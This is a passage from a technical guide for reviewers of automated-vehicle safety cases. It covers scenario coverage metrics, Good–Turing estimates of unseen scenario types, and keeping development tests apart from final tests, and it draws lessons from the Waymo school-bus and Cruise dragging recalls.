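They applied this to highD, the drone recordings of German motorways, and found 2,992 cut-ins. Their 18 tags describe the surrounding vehicles' type, position, relative speed and movements. With a target of 100, the coverage of cut-ins is 100%. With a target of 1,000, three tags fall short: a vehicle alongside on the left (161 cut-ins), a vehicle alongside on the right (166) and a vehicle changing lanes to the right (987). The coverage is therefore

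(15 × 1,000 + 161 + 166 + 987) / (18 × 1,000) = 91%

None of the 18 tags describes the weather, the light or the size of the gap. If the ODD includes rain but the recordings contain no cut-ins in rain, adding a rain tag lowers the coverage at a target of 100 only to 18/19, or 95%. The reviewer should therefore look at the combinations with the fewest examples rather than the average. The reviewer should also ask for counts of pairs of conditions, because each condition is counted separately and a set with plenty of cut-ins in rain and plenty at night may have none in rain at night.

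Vague categories also inflate coverage. About 75% of the recorded moments in highD belonged to at least one of the study's ten categories, and adding "no vehicle ahead" would raise this to 100%. A single category called "driving on a motorway" would also give 100% coverage, but it would reveal almost nothing about what happened. Low coverage can be harmless if the missing combinations can't occur, such as rain inside a tunnel. De Gelder and colleagues do not specify how much coverage is enough, so the authority and the manufacturer should agree on a minimum before the tests.

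The reviewer also needs to know which parameter values the manufacturer excluded. The TNO review describes a method that treats the range containing 99% of recorded values as reasonably foreseeable. At the earlier example rate of 0.2 cut-ins per kilometre, leaving out 1% of cut-ins means a car meets an excluded one every 500 km. Some of these are harmless, such as merges far ahead of the car, but the manufacturer should have to show that the dangerous ones are much rarer.

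### Check whether new data still reveal new scenario types

If the catalogue is nearly complete, additional recordings should contain few new types of scenario. A simple check, known as saturation, is to plot the number of distinct types against the distance recorded and see whether the curve flattens. De Gelder and colleagues point out in the review that such a curve can't show what percentage of types the catalogue covers, because nobody knows the total number of types.

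A statistical formula, the Good–Turing estimate, gives a more useful figure. The chance that the next scenario belongs to an unseen type is roughly

number of types seen exactly once / number of scenarios recorded

If 20 types occur exactly once among 50,000 scenarios, the chance that the next scenario is of a type missing from the catalogue is 1 in 2,500. The curve will look almost flat. But suppose a fleet of ten thousand cars each drive 200 km a day and encounter one scenario per kilometre. The fleet would then meet missing types about 800 times a day.

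The estimate assumes that future driving resembles the recordings. Recordings made only in one city in summer don't show which types occur there in winter. The reviewer should ask for recordings from a different place or season and count the types that haven't appeared before. The definition of a type must stay fixed, because merging similar types also flattens the curve.

### Keep development tests out of the final assessment

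Developers normally fix faults until the car passes their tests, so a perfect score on those tests is expected. The final assessment needs scenarios that the developers have not seen, as the American rules for military AI require. If a car passes all 500 development tests but fails 9 of 300 new ones, the best estimate of its failure rate on new tests of that kind is 3%. Pooling the two sets would give a misleading 1.1%.

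The reviewer should ask who had access to the final tests and how often the manufacturer ran them. Once developers use a failure in the final set to improve the software, that set becomes a development set, and the next assessment needs a new final set.

A development test that nearly copies a final test can also reveal the answer to it. One measure of similarity in the TNO review is the share of parameters that differ by more than a chosen amount. If that amount is 2 m for the gap, merges at 20 and 21 m with the same speeds count as identical. This measure is quick to calculate but ignores which differences matter. Changing the gap from 13 to 14 m crosses the limit for a preventable collision, while changing it from 100 to 101 m hardly matters. For each final test, the reviewer should ask for the most similar development test and reject pairs that come from the same recorded event.

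### What companies do in practice

*Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2023) reports on 10 interviews with 13 people from seven companies in Sweden, four of which make vehicles and three of which are IT firms.

Ten of the 13 interviewees defined critical scenarios by the danger to the vehicle or other road users. Others used "critical" for sensor failures, very rare events or every relevant scenario. A reviewer who compares the proportion of critical tests in two manufacturers' test sets may therefore be comparing different things.

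People still selected most test scenarios by hand. Very few interviewees described using search algorithms, although all who discussed them were interested. Each method had its own weakness:

- Lists from experts were a quick start but soon stopped improving coverage.
- Recorded data were expensive, and a new sensor layout could force a company to collect them again.
- Search algorithms found many dangerous cases, but it was hard to tell which could really happen.

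Interviewees also lacked good criteria for judging whether a scenario was realistic, relevant or probable, and they didn't know how complete their sets of scenarios were. The reviewer should ask which method produced each scenario, because a set that comes entirely from one method probably has that method's gaps.

The study is better at showing which problems exist than how common they are. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and recommendations, and kept the questions general to avoid company secrets. The interviews date from 2022, so the use of search algorithms may have grown since. An earlier survey by Lou and colleagues, with 10 interviews and 100 online responses, also found an unmet need to identify corner cases and unexpected scenarios.

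### Waymo's school buses: a serious failure in a routine scenario

Stopping for a school bus is a baseline scenario because it is foreseeable and requires no emergency braking. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless car failing this scenario in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car approached the bus from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while the stop arm was extended, passing close to children who were getting off.

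Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was in the way and drove on. The priority-vehicle feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so a tester who checked only the new prediction software could have missed it. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

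Proximity measures can miss this failure. If the car passes the bus in another lane, their paths don't meet and the time to collision (TTC) is infinite, even if a child is standing still on the kerb. But if the car passes at 30 km/h and the child steps out 5 m ahead, the car will hit the child at about 21 km/h, even with the reaction time and braking that the EU assumes. A suitable test requires the car to stay stopped until the bus has withdrawn its stop arm and switched off its red lights.

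Ordinary test driving would probably have missed the fault too. Waymo's fleet drives two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so the 12 citations amount to one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a 100,000-mile test drive would have had only about an 8% chance of producing a citation. A tester can instead repeat a stopped-bus scenario with every software release, without waiting to encounter a bus on the road.

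Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, but in the Austin incident the following January, a remote assistant gave a car the wrong answer about a bus. According to the preliminary report from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, but six vehicles, including the Waymo car, then passed the bus. Comparing the car with those other drivers would make its violation look normal, but a careful driver would have waited. The case also shows that testing only the driving software is too narrow if the car can ask a person for advice.

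NHTSA has since opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March.

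### Cruise: the danger after the first impact

In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed in the next lane. A robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, couldn't stop in time and hit the pedestrian too. It then tried to pull over, as programmed, and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (6 m), according to Autoblog (2023).

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the collision detection software in 950 vehicles. After certain crashes, the software could make a car pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* notes that this response could increase the risk of injury.

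A test that ends at the first contact would miss the dragging. If the collision was unavoidable, the car might pass for having reduced its impact speed. Pulling over after a minor bump is often sensible, because a stopped car can cause another crash, but it is dangerous when a person is under or in front of the car. Testers should therefore continue the scenario until the car comes to a final stop, and vary where the person ends up and what the sensors can still detect. The car should pass only if it stays still whenever it can't rule out that moving would hurt someone.

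Cruise estimated that, without the software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Insurance Journal (2023). If all 950 cars drove 200 km a day, the fleet would have one such collision every 3 to 28 months. An event this rare will almost never appear in test drives, but a company that plans to run a large fleet for years has to expect it.

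### Use field reports to reclassify scenarios

Reports from cars in service should change the catalogue as well as the software. In the TNO review, de Gelder and colleagues give monitoring two jobs here: checking the assumed exposure and finding new scenarios for the database. The manufacturer also has to decide where each scenario belongs:

| Report from the field | Change to the catalogue |
|---|---|
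| The car breaks a serious rule in a routine situation | Keep the scenario in the baseline, add the rule to the pass criteria, and create critical versions, such as a child stepping out |
| A routine scenario turns out to require emergency braking | Move the parameter values concerned to the critical class |
| A critical scenario is more common than assumed | Keep it critical, but raise its exposure and recalculate the risk |
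| New software handles a critical scenario with gentle braking | Move it to the baseline for that software, and repeat the test with every release |
| A crash continues after the first impact | Extend the critical scenario and add criteria for the car's later behaviour |

A violation at a school bus shows that the baseline test had the wrong pass criteria or did not cover the situation, but it doesn't make every stopped bus a critical scenario.

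After a fix, the manufacturer will want to move the scenario into the "known and not hazardous" area of ISO 21448, but installing new software is not enough evidence to justify the move. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of school-bus citations had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level, Waymo would need to drive about 36 million miles without a citation, which would take 18 weeks at two million miles a week. Those weeks should fall in term time, so the summer holidays weaken the evidence from the months without citations since March.

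Citations also depend on someone noticing and reporting the violation. The first known event in Waymo's recall report led to no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring. The reviewer should therefore ask how many stopped school buses the cars encountered and how many they passed illegally, counted the same way before and after the fix.
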